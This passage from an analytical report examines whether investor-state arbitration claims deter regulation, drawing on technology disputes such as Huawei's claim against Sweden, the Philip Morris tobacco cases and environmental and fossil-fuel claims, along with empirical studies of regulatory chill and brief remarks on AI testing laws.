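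Even with a security exception, a government may not be able to predict what it will owe, because tribunals can reach different decisions on the same facts and a similar defence. India cancelled a satellite contract with the company Devas, citing national security, and two groups of investors brought separate claims. White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation* compares the outcomes. One tribunal rejected India's security defence. The other decided that security concerns accounted for 60 percent of the cancellation and reduced the damages.

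As a last resort, a state can plead necessity. It has to show that an essential interest faced a grave and imminent danger and that its measure was the only way to prevent it. A law that requires testing before anyone has found a dangerous capability would rarely qualify, because the danger isn't yet imminent and less strict measures are usually available.

### Technology claims so far

Lightfoot and colleagues list 14 technology disputes since 2003. None concerns an AI safety rule, and most aren't about new regulation. Nine were pending when they wrote. Of the other five, the state won one, one was discontinued, two were settled, and Uber's never became a formal claim. The only payment they report is $3.5 million, which settled IBM's case against Ecuador. These cases are too few to estimate a company's chance of winning, but they don't suggest that technology companies win easily.

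The table shows the disputes that come closest to technology regulation, including some that White & Case describes.

| Investor and state | What the investor objects to | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Uber and Colombia | Order to stop ride-hailing | Notice in 2019, no claim registered |
| Vercara and Colombia | Refusal to renew the contract for ".co" web addresses | Colombia won |
| Einarsson and Canada | Disclosure of a company's seismic data | Pending; may settle whether data is an investment |
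| Huawei and Sweden | Exclusion from 5G networks | Pending after a hearing in 2024 |
| Wingtech and the Netherlands | Emergency order over the chipmaker Nexperia | Notice sent; Wingtech threatens an $8 billion claim |
| Hikvision and Canada | Order to close its Canadian business | Claim threatened |
| Coupang's investors and South Korea | Allegedly harsher treatment after a data breach | Notices sent in early 2026 |

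Huawei's case is the most relevant to AI. In 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator banned the company's equipment from new 5G networks because the security service feared that China could use it for spying. Huawei denied being a risk and challenged the ban in the Swedish courts, which upheld it, as TelecomLead's *Court in Sweden upholds ban on Huawei sale of 5G network* reports. In January 2022 Huawei asked ICSID to arbitrate under the treaty between China and Sweden, alleging expropriation, discrimination and unfair treatment.

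In April 2023 the tribunal declined to deal with Sweden's preliminary objections separately, so Sweden had to argue the whole case (ICSID, *Procedural Order No. 3*, 2023). The tribunal held its main hearing from 25 November to 5 December 2024 (ICSID, *Procedural Order No. 8*, 2024). Lightfoot and colleagues still list the case as pending in 2026, and no award has become public since. Sweden has spent almost five years defending a decision that its own courts approved.

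An award in Huawei's claim against Sweden would show how far arbitrators defer to a government's judgement about a technology that might be dangerous but has not yet done any proven harm. AI regulators also face the problem of acting before harm occurs. But Sweden's measure excluded suppliers from one country, which makes discrimination an obvious complaint. A testing law that applied to every developer would be easier to defend, so a win for Huawei would be more relevant to a ban on a Chinese model than to a testing requirement for all models.

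Governments can also face such costs under domestic law. *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m* (Xu, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a Danish court ordered the state to pay the network operator TDC NET about $12 million for having to remove Huawei equipment. The company is Danish and won under Danish law. Even if a government left all its investment treaties, its own courts could still order it to pay for a security rule.

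## Evidence from tobacco control

Huawei's claim against Sweden is still undecided, but the cigarette company Philip Morris International has lost two treaty claims over public health rules. It sued Uruguay in 2010 and Australia in 2011, when several other governments were considering similar rules. Researchers have studied what those other governments did while the cases were pending.

In 1994 Canadian legislators considered plain packaging, which removes logos and brand colours from cigarette packs and leaves only the brand name in a standard typeface. R.J. Reynolds told a parliamentary committee that this would expropriate its trademarks under the North American Free Trade Agreement and cost Canada hundreds of millions of dollars. A 1995 Supreme Court ruling that struck down Canada's existing tobacco law ended the debate, although many people believe the company's threat kept the government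 from acting, according to IISD's *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2011). Canada introduced plain packaging in 2019.

### Uruguay

Uruguay's president, Tabaré Vázquez, was a cancer specialist who made tobacco control a priority. In 2008 and 2009 his government limited each cigarette brand to one variant and enlarged health warnings from 50 to 80 percent of the front and back of the pack. Under the one-variant rule, a company that sold Marlboro Red could no longer sell Marlboro Gold, which smokers might wrongly think is less harmful.

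Philip Morris filed its claim against Uruguay on 19 February 2010. It ran its operations from Switzerland, so it could use the 1988 treaty between the two countries. It sought about $22 million, which is small for a treaty claim. Clara Brillembourg, one of Uruguay's lawyers, thought the company wanted to show other small countries what similar rules would cost them.

Within months, Uruguay was reportedly close to weakening the rules and settling. Then Bloomberg Philanthropies, Michael Bloomberg's foundation, offered to fund its defence, and the government continued to fight the case. *International Investment Regime, Tobacco Control and Regulatory Chill* (Vytiaganets, 2021), a doctoral thesis at Birmingham City University, describes this episode.

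The money mattered because Uruguay's legal costs, C in the formula above, came to about $10.3 million. If officials had put the chance of losing at 20 percent, the expected damages would have been about $4.5 million, less than half the legal costs. A donor who pays the lawyers can therefore remove most of a government's reason to give in to a claim of this size. In 2015 Bloomberg and Bill Gates set up a fund to pay such costs for other developing countries, according to Rimmer's *The Chilling Effect*.

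The tribunal rejected all of Philip Morris's claims on 8 July 2016, more than six years after the company filed them. It held that trademark owners can stop others from using their marks but have no right to use them free of regulation. It found that the one-variant rule wasn't an expropriation because it had cost the company some profit without destroying most of the value of its business. It also found that both rules were a valid use of the state's police powers.

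Philip Morris's fair and equitable treatment claim failed because Uruguay had acted reasonably and in good faith. The tribunal let a country with limited resources rely on the international evidence behind the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a 2003 World Health Organization (WHO) treaty, instead of doing its own studies. The tribunal also held that only specific commitments, such as a promise or a contract, create legitimate expectations, according to *Investment treaty claims*, a presentation published by the Pan American Health Organization. Uruguay had made no such commitment to Philip Morris.

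Gary Born, one of the three arbitrators, partly dissented because he thought the one-variant rule was unfair to the company and that Uruguay's courts had denied it justice.

The tribunal ordered Philip Morris to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs, plus the costs of the proceedings, which Voon and Mitchell (2016) put at about $1.5 million in *Philip Morris vs. tobacco control*. The total was less than an hour of the company's revenue, which was $80.2 billion in 2013. Uruguay or its donors still had to cover roughly $3 million.

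### Australia

In April 2010 Australia announced plans to become the first country to require plain tobacco packaging. Ten months later, Philip Morris moved ownership of its Australian business from Switzerland to its Hong Kong subsidiary. Hong Kong, unlike Switzerland, had an investment treaty with Australia. In June 2011 the subsidiary notified Australia of a claim, and a spokesperson said the damages might be billions of dollars.

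Parliament passed the law anyway, and shops had to sell plain packs from December 2012. Tobacco companies lost a constitutional challenge in Australia's High Court that year. Ukraine, Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia also complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), where governments bring cases against each other and no company can win compensation. Vytiaganets thinks the tobacco industry was behind Ukraine's complaint, since Ukraine had no trade at stake.

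In December 2015 the arbitrators declined to hear the claim. They found that Philip Morris had abused its rights by reorganising mainly to gain the treaty's protection when it could already foresee the dispute. They never decided whether plain packaging broke the treaty, so other governments could learn little from Australia's victory about their own chances, especially against a tobacco company that had owned its local business through a treaty country for years.

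Documents released in 2019 showed that Australia spent almost A$24 million on the case and recovered only half. In April 2011, the Australian government said it would stop accepting investor-state arbitration in trade agreements, partly because of tobacco. Later, the countries negotiating the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a large trade agreement, agreed that members could exclude tobacco rules from investor-state claims.

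### New Zealand's wait

New Zealand's government decided in February 2013 to adopt plain packaging but gave legal risk as its reason for waiting. Tariana Turia, the associate health minister, said the government would "wait and see what happens with Australia's legal cases" and might delay the law if necessary.

| Date | Legal challenges | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| February 2013 | Both Philip Morris claims and the WTO complaints pending | Government decides on plain packaging |
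| February 2014 | All still pending | Bill passes its first reading, then stalls |
| May 2016 | Tribunal's ruling for Australia becomes public | Government consults on the detailed rules |
| July 2016 | Uruguay wins | Bill still before Parliament |
| September 2016 | WTO complaints pending | Parliament passes the law |
| May 2017 | Press reports that Australia has won at the WTO | Government adopts the detailed rules |
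| March 2018 | Official WTO ruling expected | Rules take effect |

Australia had plain packs in shops about two years and seven months after announcing the policy. New Zealand took just over five years, roughly two and a half years longer. In *Constraining Government Regulatory Authority*, a dissertation comparing the two countries and Uruguay, Crosbie concluded that the industry's trade threats delayed new pack rules only in New Zealand.

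Vytiaganets doubts that investment claims caused much of the delay. Both Philip Morris cases were over by July 2016, yet the government adopted the detailed rules only after the WTO result leaked in May 2017. The law professor Jane Kelsey noted that tobacco companies had urged ministers to wait for the WTO. Vytiaganets also suspects that governments sometimes use arbitration as a public excuse for delays they want for other reasons.

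The WTO explanation is a good one, but it fits the last eight months better than the earlier years. The bill made no progress for about two years, then started moving again just as the first arbitration ruling came out. That same month, the High Court in London upheld Britain's plain packaging law, which probably also reassured New Zealand's lawyers. Parliament passed the law in September 2016, while the WTO complaints were still unresolved.

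New Zealand is good evidence that fear of legal challenges delayed a health rule, but we can't tell from it how much of the delay came from investment treaties. The government referred to Australia's "legal cases" without separating the investment treaty case from the others.

### Smaller and poorer countries

Smaller countries may have given up more. Jamaica reduced its planned health warnings from 75 to 60 percent of the pack under legal threat, according to *Threats and Allegations* by Tobacco Free Kids, an American advocacy group that helped fight Philip Morris. The group also describes threatening letters to Moldova. Namibia passed a tobacco law in 2010, but *The New York Times* reported in December 2013 that fear of an expensive legal battle had kept the country from carrying out any of the law's main provisions. Namibia's health minister said the industry had sent "bundles and bundles"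 of letters.

The evidence for other reported delays is weaker. Vytiaganets cites claims that Costa Rica and Paraguay delayed tobacco rules until the Philip Morris cases ended. But a search of available debates and committee papers from both countries found no legislator who said the rules might break a treaty. Ministers may still have worried about this in private.

Ireland and Britain approved plain packaging in March 2015 and France did so that December, before either ruling was public. These rich countries could better afford to defend a claim than Namibia.

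### Moehlecke's comparison of 95 countries

In *Information and risk*, Moehlecke (2017) tested whether the Philip Morris cases made governments hold back on anti-smoking policies. She used monthly data on 95 countries from 1973 to 2016 to measure how quickly these policies spread from one country to another. While the cases were pending, the challenged policies spread more slowly than comparable unchallenged ones.

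Comparing policies is a clever way to estimate what governments would have done without Philip Morris's challenges. A government that depends on tobacco taxes or cares little about public health will probably be slow to adopt any anti-smoking policy. If it is slow to adopt only the policies that Philip Morris challenged, the challenge is a more likely cause of the delay.

Moehlecke also interviewed officials and others involved in the disputes. Governments with little experience of arbitration waited to see how the cases went. Once they knew more, rich countries adopted the policies promptly, but developing countries did not. This fits the formula above, because the rulings lowered every government's estimate of p, the chance of losing, but a poor country still had to worry about C, which it must pay up front even if it wins.

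Moehlecke published a later version online in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2019, subtitled "Limited Challenges to State Sovereignty". According to PoliSciData's summary, *Investment Disputes Hit Anti-Smoking Rules*, the disputes significantly delayed two of the challenged rules but had no effect on related policies that companies had not challenged. Philip Morris's legal challenges therefore did not make governments more cautious about tobacco control in general.

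The result has some weaknesses. Philip Morris challenged the newest and strictest rules, which might have spread slowly even without a lawsuit. No country had tried plain packaging before December 2012, and a cautious health minister could reasonably have wanted to know whether it reduced smoking before adopting it. Vytiaganets notes that the data came from campaign groups and were probably incomplete. The data also end in 2016, the year both rulings became public, so they give little evidence on whether developing countries adopted the rules later.

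### Tobin's debates and Vytiaganets's five countries

Two other researchers looked for the reasons behind governments' decisions. Tobin (2018), in *The Social Cost of International Investment Agreements*, searched the records of Latin American legislatures for signs that politicians worried about treaty claims. Legislators there probably knew about the case against Uruguay. Twelve of 17 Spanish- and English-speaking countries in the region published enough records to search.

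Tobin found concerns in Chile, Guatemala, Honduras, Mexico and Uruguay that new tobacco rules could lead to costly arbitration, but found none in the other seven countries. Tobin concluded that fear of arbitration had delayed or reduced packaging laws in several countries, and called this troubling because governments may have given up more authority than they expected when they signed the treaties.

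The records show that legislators heard the argument, but they are weaker evidence that it changed the laws, because a politician who opposes a tobacco law for other reasons will readily cite a treaty. Honduras, for instance, was challenging Australia's law at the WTO. Excluding Uruguay, which was already defending a claim, the worry came up in four countries out of 11.

Vytiaganets's thesis covers Armenia, Azerbaijan, Belarus, Georgia and Ukraine, which all had weak tobacco rules and many investment treaties. Vytiaganets compared each country's laws with the Framework Convention, collected the reasons officials gave for opposing stricter rules, scored investment treaties for how well they protected public health measures, and checked past treaty claims.

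None of these tests produced direct evidence of regulatory chill. No tobacco company had brought a treaty claim against any of the five governments. Georgia had faced 13 claims over other matters but kept signing investment treaties. Officials were generally unaware that the treaties could limit their choices, so fear of the treaties is unlikely to have deterred them.

Officials feared losing state revenue. Ukraine's economy minister opposed a tobacco bill because it would cost the budget 4 billion hryvnias. The president of Belarus resisted a higher tobacco tax because tobacco and alcohol earned the state so much money. In 2015 Georgia gave tobacco producers about €1.5 million and spent €20,000 on tobacco control. Vytiaganets also found strong industry lobbying, especially in Ukraine, and concluded that the five countries' tobacco rules would probably have been just as weak without any treaties.

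That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. No tobacco company had publicly threatened these governments with arbitration, so the thesis can't show how the governments would have responded to a threat. Vytiaganets acknowledges that some evidence may not be public. But the findings suggest that a treaty has little effect on officials until a company, or news from another country, draws their attention to it.

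The thesis is also some of the best evidence in this literature for investment conditionality without a treaty. Officials feared that factories and jobs would leave, and this fear, the deference Lindblom described, was enough to stall tobacco laws for years. But they also worried about tax revenue, which a higher cigarette tax or a larger warning reduces if people smoke less, wherever the factory is. Only the fear of losing the factory involves an investor's decision.

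### Did the states' victories refute regulatory chill?

Supporters of arbitration saw the rulings as proof that regulatory chill is a myth. Nikos Lavranos, a specialist in investment arbitration, argued this in Wolters Kluwer's *After Philip Morris II* in summer 2016. Australia and Uruguay kept their laws, and the tribunals considered the evidence carefully and sided with the governments. Gloria Maria Alvarez and colleagues, including Lavranos, also argued that the cases had not chilled the disputed laws.

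Critics reply that regulatory chill takes effect before any ruling. Australia and Uruguay refused to give in, so their cases are weak evidence about governments that dropped a rule after receiving a threatening letter. Uruguay itself reportedly came close to giving in before it won. According to Rimmer, Margaret Chan, then head of the WHO, warned in 2012, while both cases were pending, that when one country falters under costly litigation, others planning similar rules are likely to follow.

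Lavranos's view of the Uruguay case also helps the critics. Lavranos thought the dissent had more merit and the majority had deferred too much to the state. If a specialist who had read the whole ruling thought Philip Morris should have won on some points, a health ministry in 2010 could hardly have been sure that the company would lose.

Luke Nottage, an Australian law professor who is sceptical about how widespread regulatory chill is, replied to Lavranos in the comments and proposed a better test. If many countries copied Uruguay's rules after the ruling, that would suggest they had been holding back. If they copied Australia's only after the WTO case ended, that case would be the more likely reason for the delay, though they might also have been waiting for evidence that plain packaging worked. Lavranos conceded that two rulings can't fully disprove chill, but said nobody had yet produced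 facts to support it.

### Delay or prevention

The Canadian Cancer Society (2025) counts 27 countries and territories that have since adopted plain packaging, up from nine in 2018 according to its press release, and says 14 more are working on it. Tobacco in Australia's *International flow-on effects* reports that the rules were in force in 25 of the 27 by October 2025. Tobacco Free Kids' *Standardized or Plain Packaging* counts 29 countries since Australia.

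On Nottage's test, the timing fits the WTO case better than the investment claims. The WTO panel ruled for Australia in June 2018, and two-thirds of the 27 adopted plain packaging after 2018. Thailand published its detailed rules in December 2018, and Uruguay enacted a plain packaging law the same month (WHO 2023). Uruguay's law went further than the rules it had spent six years defending. But by then governments also had several years of evidence from Australia, and many could copy a neighbour's law.

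The first six countries to put plain packaging into effect were Australia, France, Britain, Norway, Ireland and New Zealand, all of them rich. Thailand and Uruguay followed within two years of New Zealand. Moehlecke found that developing countries failed to adopt the challenged policies after the rulings, but for at least some of them, that failure now looks like a longer delay.

The disputes over plain packaging probably delayed some governments by a few years, but there is little sign that they stopped any permanently. It is harder to tell whether smaller concessions were also temporary. A government that cut its warnings from 75 to 60 percent of the pack, as Jamaica did, still has a warning law and has less reason to return to the subject.

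Most countries still do not require plain packaging, although the Framework Convention's guidelines recommend that its more than 180 members consider it. Fear of arbitration is a poor explanation today, since Philip Morris lost both its cases and Australia won at the WTO. Lobbying and the tax revenue and jobs that tobacco provides are more likely reasons. Vytiaganets found these obstacles in the five post-Soviet countries.

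## Evidence from environmental regulation

Philip Morris challenged the tobacco rules of two countries, but investors have challenged environmental rules in dozens, over mines, power stations, pesticides and waste, so researchers can look for regulatory chill on a larger scale. Most researchers began with individual cases, which provide evidence both for and against it.

### Governments that gave way and governments that held firm

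In 2008 the German city of Hamburg restricted how much river water a new coal-fired power station could use for cooling, partly to protect fish in the Elbe. The owner, Sweden's state-owned energy company Vattenfall, claimed about €1.4 billion from Germany under the Energy Charter Treaty. The two sides settled, and Hamburg issued a more favourable permit. Berge and Berger, in *Does investor-state dispute settlement lead to regulatory chill?*, count this as a prominent example of regulatory chill. Vattenfall had also sued in a local court, so Hamburg might have lost even without the treaty. But the city had good reason to worry about the fish. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany had approved the plant without properly assessing the harm to migrating fish.

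Ghana stopped new mining in its protected forests in 1996. American, Canadian and South African companies threatened arbitration, and the government then let a small group of companies mine there. Sources in Ghana told Tienhaara that officials worried more about the country's reputation than about losing a case. Canada and South Africa had no investment treaty in force with Ghana at the time, although their companies might have been able to use another country's treaty. The officials' main fear was therefore the loss of future investment, or q × V in the formula above, and the threat of arbitration raised that fear.

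In 2010 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights asked Guatemala to suspend the Marlin gold mine, which belonged to the Canadian company Goldcorp. The government agreed, then changed its mind, reportedly because it feared an expensive claim. The commission dropped its request the following year, which gave the government another reason to leave the mine open.

Other governments went ahead with regulation despite investors' claims. California decided in 1999 to ban MTBE, a petrol additive that had leaked into its groundwater. Methanex, a Canadian company that made one of the additive's ingredients, claimed almost $1 billion from the United States. Officials delayed the ban by a year because they worried about the supply of a substitute, but it took effect while the case was pending. Methanex lost in 2005. Canada also phased out most farm uses of the insecticide lindane despite a claim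 by the American manufacturer Chemtura, which lost in 2010.

El Salvador refused to let the Canadian company Pacific Rim open a gold mine because of the risk to the country's water. President Antonio Saca indicated that he would rather pay than issue the permit. The company brought a claim that eventually reached $250 million. El Salvador won in October 2016, after defending its refusal for seven years, and five months later its parliament banned all metal mining. One commentator thought the pending case had scared the government away from such measures, and the timing fits. In December 2024, with no claim pending over the ban, parliament repealed it at the urging of President Nayib Bukele, who wanted the income from gold.

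### Why famous cases can't show how common chill is

Berge and Berger suspect that researchers have often picked cases because they already knew that a government had backed down. Governments and investors rarely publicise concessions, because ministers don't want to admit that they abandoned a good rule out of fear and investors don't want to look like bullies. The few cases that become known are therefore probably extreme.

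Suppose investors threaten 1,000 governments with arbitration, and 100 of them concede. Journalists report half of the concessions, because they make good stories, but only 5 percent of the 900 refusals. The public therefore knows of 50 concessions and 45 refusals. The government conceded in more than half of these known cases, although the true share is 10 percent.

Governments that drop a rule as soon as they get a threatening letter rarely face a formal claim, so databases of claims leave out the clearest examples of chill. Evidence from settlements is also limited. IISD's *Investor–State Disputes in the Fossil Fuel Industry* (2022) reports that nearly all settlements in fossil-fuel arbitrations are confidential, so their effect on public policy is unknown.

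Evidence against chill is also hard to recognise. A government that adopts a rule may have considered the risk of a claim and accepted it, or its officials may not have thought about treaties at all. The rule looks the same in both cases, but only the first government resisted pressure. Researchers have tried to address these problems by interviewing the officials who write the rules and by comparing many countries.

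### What Canadian officials told researchers

Canada is a good place to study this question because it has faced many claims under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and its officials are free to talk. Van Harten and Scott (2016) interviewed 51 insiders, mostly current or former officials in environment and trade ministries, for *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals*, which focuses on Ontario.

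Their account for IISD describes how ministries vet proposals. A government lawyer in an Ontario environment-related ministry checked one to four proposals a year for compliance with trade and investment agreements, and said NAFTA's investment chapter "is the one that really bites". In another large province, a dozen trade ministry staff reviewed measures hundreds of times a year. Lawyers and civil servants usually settle any concerns before a proposal reaches the minister. A former political adviser to Ontario's cabinet expected most ministers to deny that chill exists, because they have never seen a decision it affected, but expected an honest government lawyer to admit it.

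Officials in federal environmental policy traced the caution to 1997, when the American company Ethyl sued Canada over a ban on a petrol additive. According to a former trade adviser, the claim intimidated officials so much that they expected Canada to lose over almost any policy. Later settlements seemed small to some officials. One called C$15 million "pocket change", but another said it was a lot for an environment ministry, even if it did not come from the ministry's own budget. The legal costs and years of staff time also deterred officials.

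Political support could outweigh the risk of a claim. Ontario banned the cosmetic use of pesticides on lawns in 2008 even though officials knew of this risk. Several interviewees doubted that the ban would have survived without overwhelming public support.

Van Harten and Scott think it "safe to conclude" that investor-state dispute settlement (ISDS) leads to regulatory chill. Their interviews show that ministries changed how they make decisions. The interviews are weaker evidence of how many rules changed as a result, because a lawyer who reviews four proposals a year may approve all of them. Some trade officials also seemed to use treaty risk to argue against environmental rules they already disliked for other reasons.

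Christine Côté's doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, *A Chilling Effect?* (2014), reached the opposite conclusion. She interviewed and surveyed Canadian federal regulators in health, safety and the environment, and tracked their rules from 1998 to 2013. If claims had chilled regulation, the rules should have stagnated or weakened, and regulators should at least have known about the treaties. The growth in new rules slowed, but the rules became stricter and more comprehensive.

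In a later article, Côté reports that only 12 percent of the regulators in the survey knew of any threatened investment disputes. Of those aware of disputes, 42 percent said this did not influence their work at all, so at most about 7 percent of all the regulators could have felt any influence. The regulators paid more attention to the World Trade Organization and often could not tell one trade agreement from another.

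The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tienhaara points out that an ordinary regulator can be unaware of investment law while a government lawyer checks every draft against it. Côté also found greater awareness among senior officials and in agencies that had been involved in a dispute. But if lawyers had often blocked or severely weakened proposals, federal rules should not have become so much stricter over the fifteen years Côté covers. Chill could still have made some of those rules less strict than they would otherwise have been.

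### Berge and Berger's 112 countries

Tarald Laudal Berge and Axel Berger tested whether governments adopt fewer environmental rules after investors sue them. They collected 855 treaty claims filed against 112 countries by 2017 and read the documents to identify the 133 that challenged an environmental measure. For each country and year, they counted new environmental laws, regulations and policies in a United Nations database. They compared each country with itself over time, allowing for factors such as income, population, democracy, emissions and membership of environmental agreements.

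They found no overall chill. On average, one more pending environmental claim changed the number of new rules by almost nothing, and the estimate is precise enough to make an average fall of more than about 1.5 percent unlikely. Losing a case made no measurable difference either, but that result is much less informative because the data contain only about 15 instances of a country losing an environmental claim in a given year. The estimate is compatible with anything from 17 percent fewer rules the next year to 37 percent more.

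The average combines opposite patterns in different countries. Berge and Berger scored each government's capacity to regulate from about −2 to 2, using World Bank indicators of the quality of its regulation and civil service. Pending claims were associated with fewer new rules where capacity was high and more where it was low. The estimates imply roughly the following effects.

| Capacity score | Example | Effect of one more pending environmental claim on new environmental rules that year |
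|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | Venezuela | 18 percent more |
| −0.8 | Egypt | 13 percent more |
| 0.3 | Mexico | 5 percent more |
| 1.0 | – | No change |
| 1.8 | Canada | 5 percent fewer |

Berge and Berger found chill only at scores of about 1.5 or higher. Seven countries in their sample averaged above 1.5: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. They had predicted this pattern, contrary to the usual view that poor countries are the most vulnerable. A well-organised government is more likely to tell its environment ministry about a claim, and the ministry is more likely to hold back similar rules while lawyers study the risk.

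They call the increase in low-capacity states "regulatory heating". A government might regulate more out of defiance, but they think it more likely that news of the claims never reaches the people who write the rules. That wouldn't explain why regulation increases, only why it continues as before. It is also possible that some governments, such as Venezuela's, were intervening heavily in the economy, which led to both more rules and more claims. The estimate for Venezuela is also hard to believe when extrapolated, because it implies that ten pending claims would multiply the country's environmental rules by five.

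The published version of the research, *Do Investor-State Dispute Settlement Cases Influence Domestic Environmental Regulation?* (Berge and Berger, 2021), kept the central result but stated it more cautiously. It reports a stronger negative relationship between claims and regulation in states with high bureaucratic capacity than in low-capacity ones. The article's summary doesn't mention any increase in regulation in low-capacity states, so that part of the finding is less secure.

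The measure of regulation has problems too. It counts a minor amendment and a landmark law equally, and it includes laws that weaken protection. The pattern held up in most of the paper's checks but disappeared with the plain number of rules instead of its logarithm. Investors also filed nearly 40 of the 133 environmental claims against Spain, almost all over its cuts to renewable energy subsidies. If those claims made Spain reluctant to cut more subsidies, they protected the environment.

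The design also doesn't capture some kinds of chill, such as when a government gives in to a threat that never becomes a claim, or holds back after seeing a neighbour sued, as New Zealand did over tobacco. The result is therefore good evidence only that formal claims don't generally stop the countries they target from making environmental rules.

### Is some chill sound risk management?

Berge and Berger argue that the slowdown in high-capacity states may be a sign of good government. A treaty award can be very expensive, so a ministry that faces a claim should check whether its next rule might lead to another claim. This seems reasonable, and some of their evidence supports it. The data show no sign that governments regulated less after losing a case, which suggests that the slowdown is temporary. In Mexico, new environmental rules declined slightly during the first wave of NAFTA claims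 and increased again as tribunals resolved those claims.

Whether a pause makes sense depends on how much harm the delayed rule would have prevented. In the earlier example with damages of €60 million, a government with a 30 percent chance of losing faced an expected cost of €23 million, which is the most it can save by waiting. Claims in Berge and Berger's data lasted 3.8 years on average. A delay of that length costs about €38 million if the rule would prevent €10 million of harm a year, but less than €8 million if it would prevent €2 million a year, in which case waiting may be wise. Waiting stops being worthwhile at about €6 million a year. We can't determine from a count of rules whether those the seven countries delayed were above or below that level.

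The case for calling regulatory chill sound is also weaker when the public bears the harm. Berge and Berger chose environmental rules for their test partly because residents suffer the pollution while the government pays the award, which they expected to give governments a strong incentive to stop regulating. A finance ministry that protects its budget this way reduces its own risk at the expense of the people who breathe the air.

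A company can also benefit from the delay. In the Duke University paper *Capital Market Incentives and Regulatory Challenges in Investor-State Dispute Settlement* (2022), Anthony Le and Lisa Yao Liu report that stock-market-listed companies were 9 to 10 percent more likely than private ones to challenge rules that apply to a whole industry. Their cases over such rules also took 1.9 years longer to resolve, even when compared with claims under the same treaty. Le and Liu suspect that listed companies drag out the cases to delay regulation, but they call their results descriptive, and large companies may simply bring more complicated claims. If they are right, a government that always pauses until a case ends lets the claimant influence how long the pause lasts.

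### The 88 abandoned rules

A government may also adopt a rule, get sued, and then drop it. Moehlecke, Thrall and Wellhausen (2023), in *Global Value Chains as a Constraint on Sovereignty*, looked for cases of this among 809 treaty claims filed between 1987 and 2017. In 371 of them, the investor challenged a specific rule that was already in force. Some of the rules were not environmental, such as one on parking meters in Vilnius. In 88 of the 371 claims, or 24 percent, the government had by 2018 changed the rule in the investor's favour or let it expire.

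| Outcome of the claim | Claims over a specific rule | Rules abandoned | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor won | 113 | 39 | 35% |
| Settled | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| State won | 98 | 20 | 20% |
| Discontinued | 14 | 3 | 21% |
| Pending | 111 | 14 | 13% |

The rows add up to slightly less than the totals in the study.

Governments abandoned more rules after losing than after winning, so the legal result made some difference. But even a state that lost could have paid the compensation and kept the rule. A state that won owed no compensation, which removed most of the expected damages (p × D in the formula), and it had already spent its legal costs (C). If legal liability were the only pressure, a winning state that still valued the rule would keep it. But governments abandoned the rule after 20 of their 98 wins, which suggests that they wanted to avoid some other loss.

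Moehlecke and colleagues think the other loss was investment and trade. Many multinational companies spread production across countries, so a factory in one place depends on parts and services from others. If a company leaves, its local suppliers can lose business too. The researchers compared countries that faced a new claim with similar countries that did not. A year after a claim, imports of parts and other inputs in the claimant's industry were about 12 percent lower, and they were still lower after four years. Neither imports of finished goods nor the country's total imports of inputs fell measurably. A claim therefore comes with a loss that officials would notice in one industry, whatever the tribunal decides.

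This fits economic leverage better than legal liability, but it isn't proof. The challenged rule might have reduced the imports by making the industry less profitable. The study also couldn't directly test whether companies with more power to disrupt trade won more concessions, because such companies may choose different rules to fight. It did find that trade in inputs was highest among the cases where a government dropped a rule after winning.

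The study also does not compare these rules with rules that nobody challenged. Governments often repeal laws, and expiry was the most common way for a challenged rule to end. Argentina's 2002 emergency law, which led to 32 of the claims, expired in 2018. Without those claims, the share of abandoned rules falls to about 17 percent. However, what happened to 116 of the 371 rules is unknown, and the study counts none of them as abandoned, so the share may be too low.

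Their main example is a repeal with several possible explanations. Mesa Power, an American wind developer, sued Canada over Ontario's scheme for buying renewable electricity, which had given preferential treatment to a group led by Samsung. Canada won in 2016, yet Ontario admitted mistakes in its green energy law in 2017 and repealed it in 2019. They argue that Ontario acted because it feared losing investment throughout the wind industry. But the World Trade Organization had already forced the province to drop its requirement for locally made equipment, high electricity bills had made the scheme unpopular, and the government that repealed the law was a new one that had campaigned against it. Mesa had wanted to build wind farms under the scheme, so the repeal was not clearly a win for the company.

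### Fossil fuels and climate policy

Tienhaara predicted in 2017 that fossil fuel companies would copy Philip Morris in suing governments to delay regulation. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries both face governments that may eventually regulate their main product out of existence. Neither depends much on a good public image, and in both, international agreements encourage many countries to adopt similar rules. Such a company gains from delay even if it loses the case, because it can keep selling in other countries while their governments wait for the outcome.

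In an earlier case, Dow AgroSciences sued Canada over Quebec's ban on a lawn pesticide and asked for only C$2 million, less than such a case usually costs. Observers concluded that Dow wanted to discourage other provinces from passing similar bans. Dow and Canada settled, and Tienhaara found no sign that the case had held back pesticide rules elsewhere in Canada.

Companies have since brought several large claims over fossil fuels, but with little success in the best-known ones.

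| Investor and state | What the investor objected to | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lone Pine and Canada | Quebec's ban on drilling under the St Lawrence River | Canada won in 2022 |
| TC Energy and the United States | Cancellation of the Keystone XL oil pipeline | Tribunal dismissed the $15 billion claim in 2024 |
| RWE, Uniper and the Netherlands | Ban on burning coal for electricity from 2030 | Both companies withdrew |
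| Rockhopper and Italy | Ban on oil and gas projects near the coast | Investor won about €190 million in 2022; a review committee annulled the award in 2025 |

None of these four governments changed its rule because of the claim, although the first Trump administration had approved Keystone XL while an earlier claim was pending. But these were wealthy states, and the outcomes came years after other governments had to decide. Elizabeth Meager reported in early 2022 that Denmark's climate minister had attributed the country's late end date for oil and gas production, 2050, to the compensation that an earlier date would have required. New Zealand's climate minister cited investor claims as a reason for not restricting existing permits further. Ministers rarely say this publicly, so the two statements are strong evidence that fear of having to compensate investors affected policy. In Denmark,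 it is less clear how much of that fear came from treaties, because oil companies there also had contractual protection.

According to Tienhaara et al. (2026), Spain has said that ISDS "serves to discourage States from promoting energy transition policies". Spain has direct experience of ISDS, having faced about 50 claims from renewable energy investors, but those claims arose because it withdrew generous subsidies. A finance minister might therefore decide never to promise such subsidies, and that would also slow the move away from fossil fuels.

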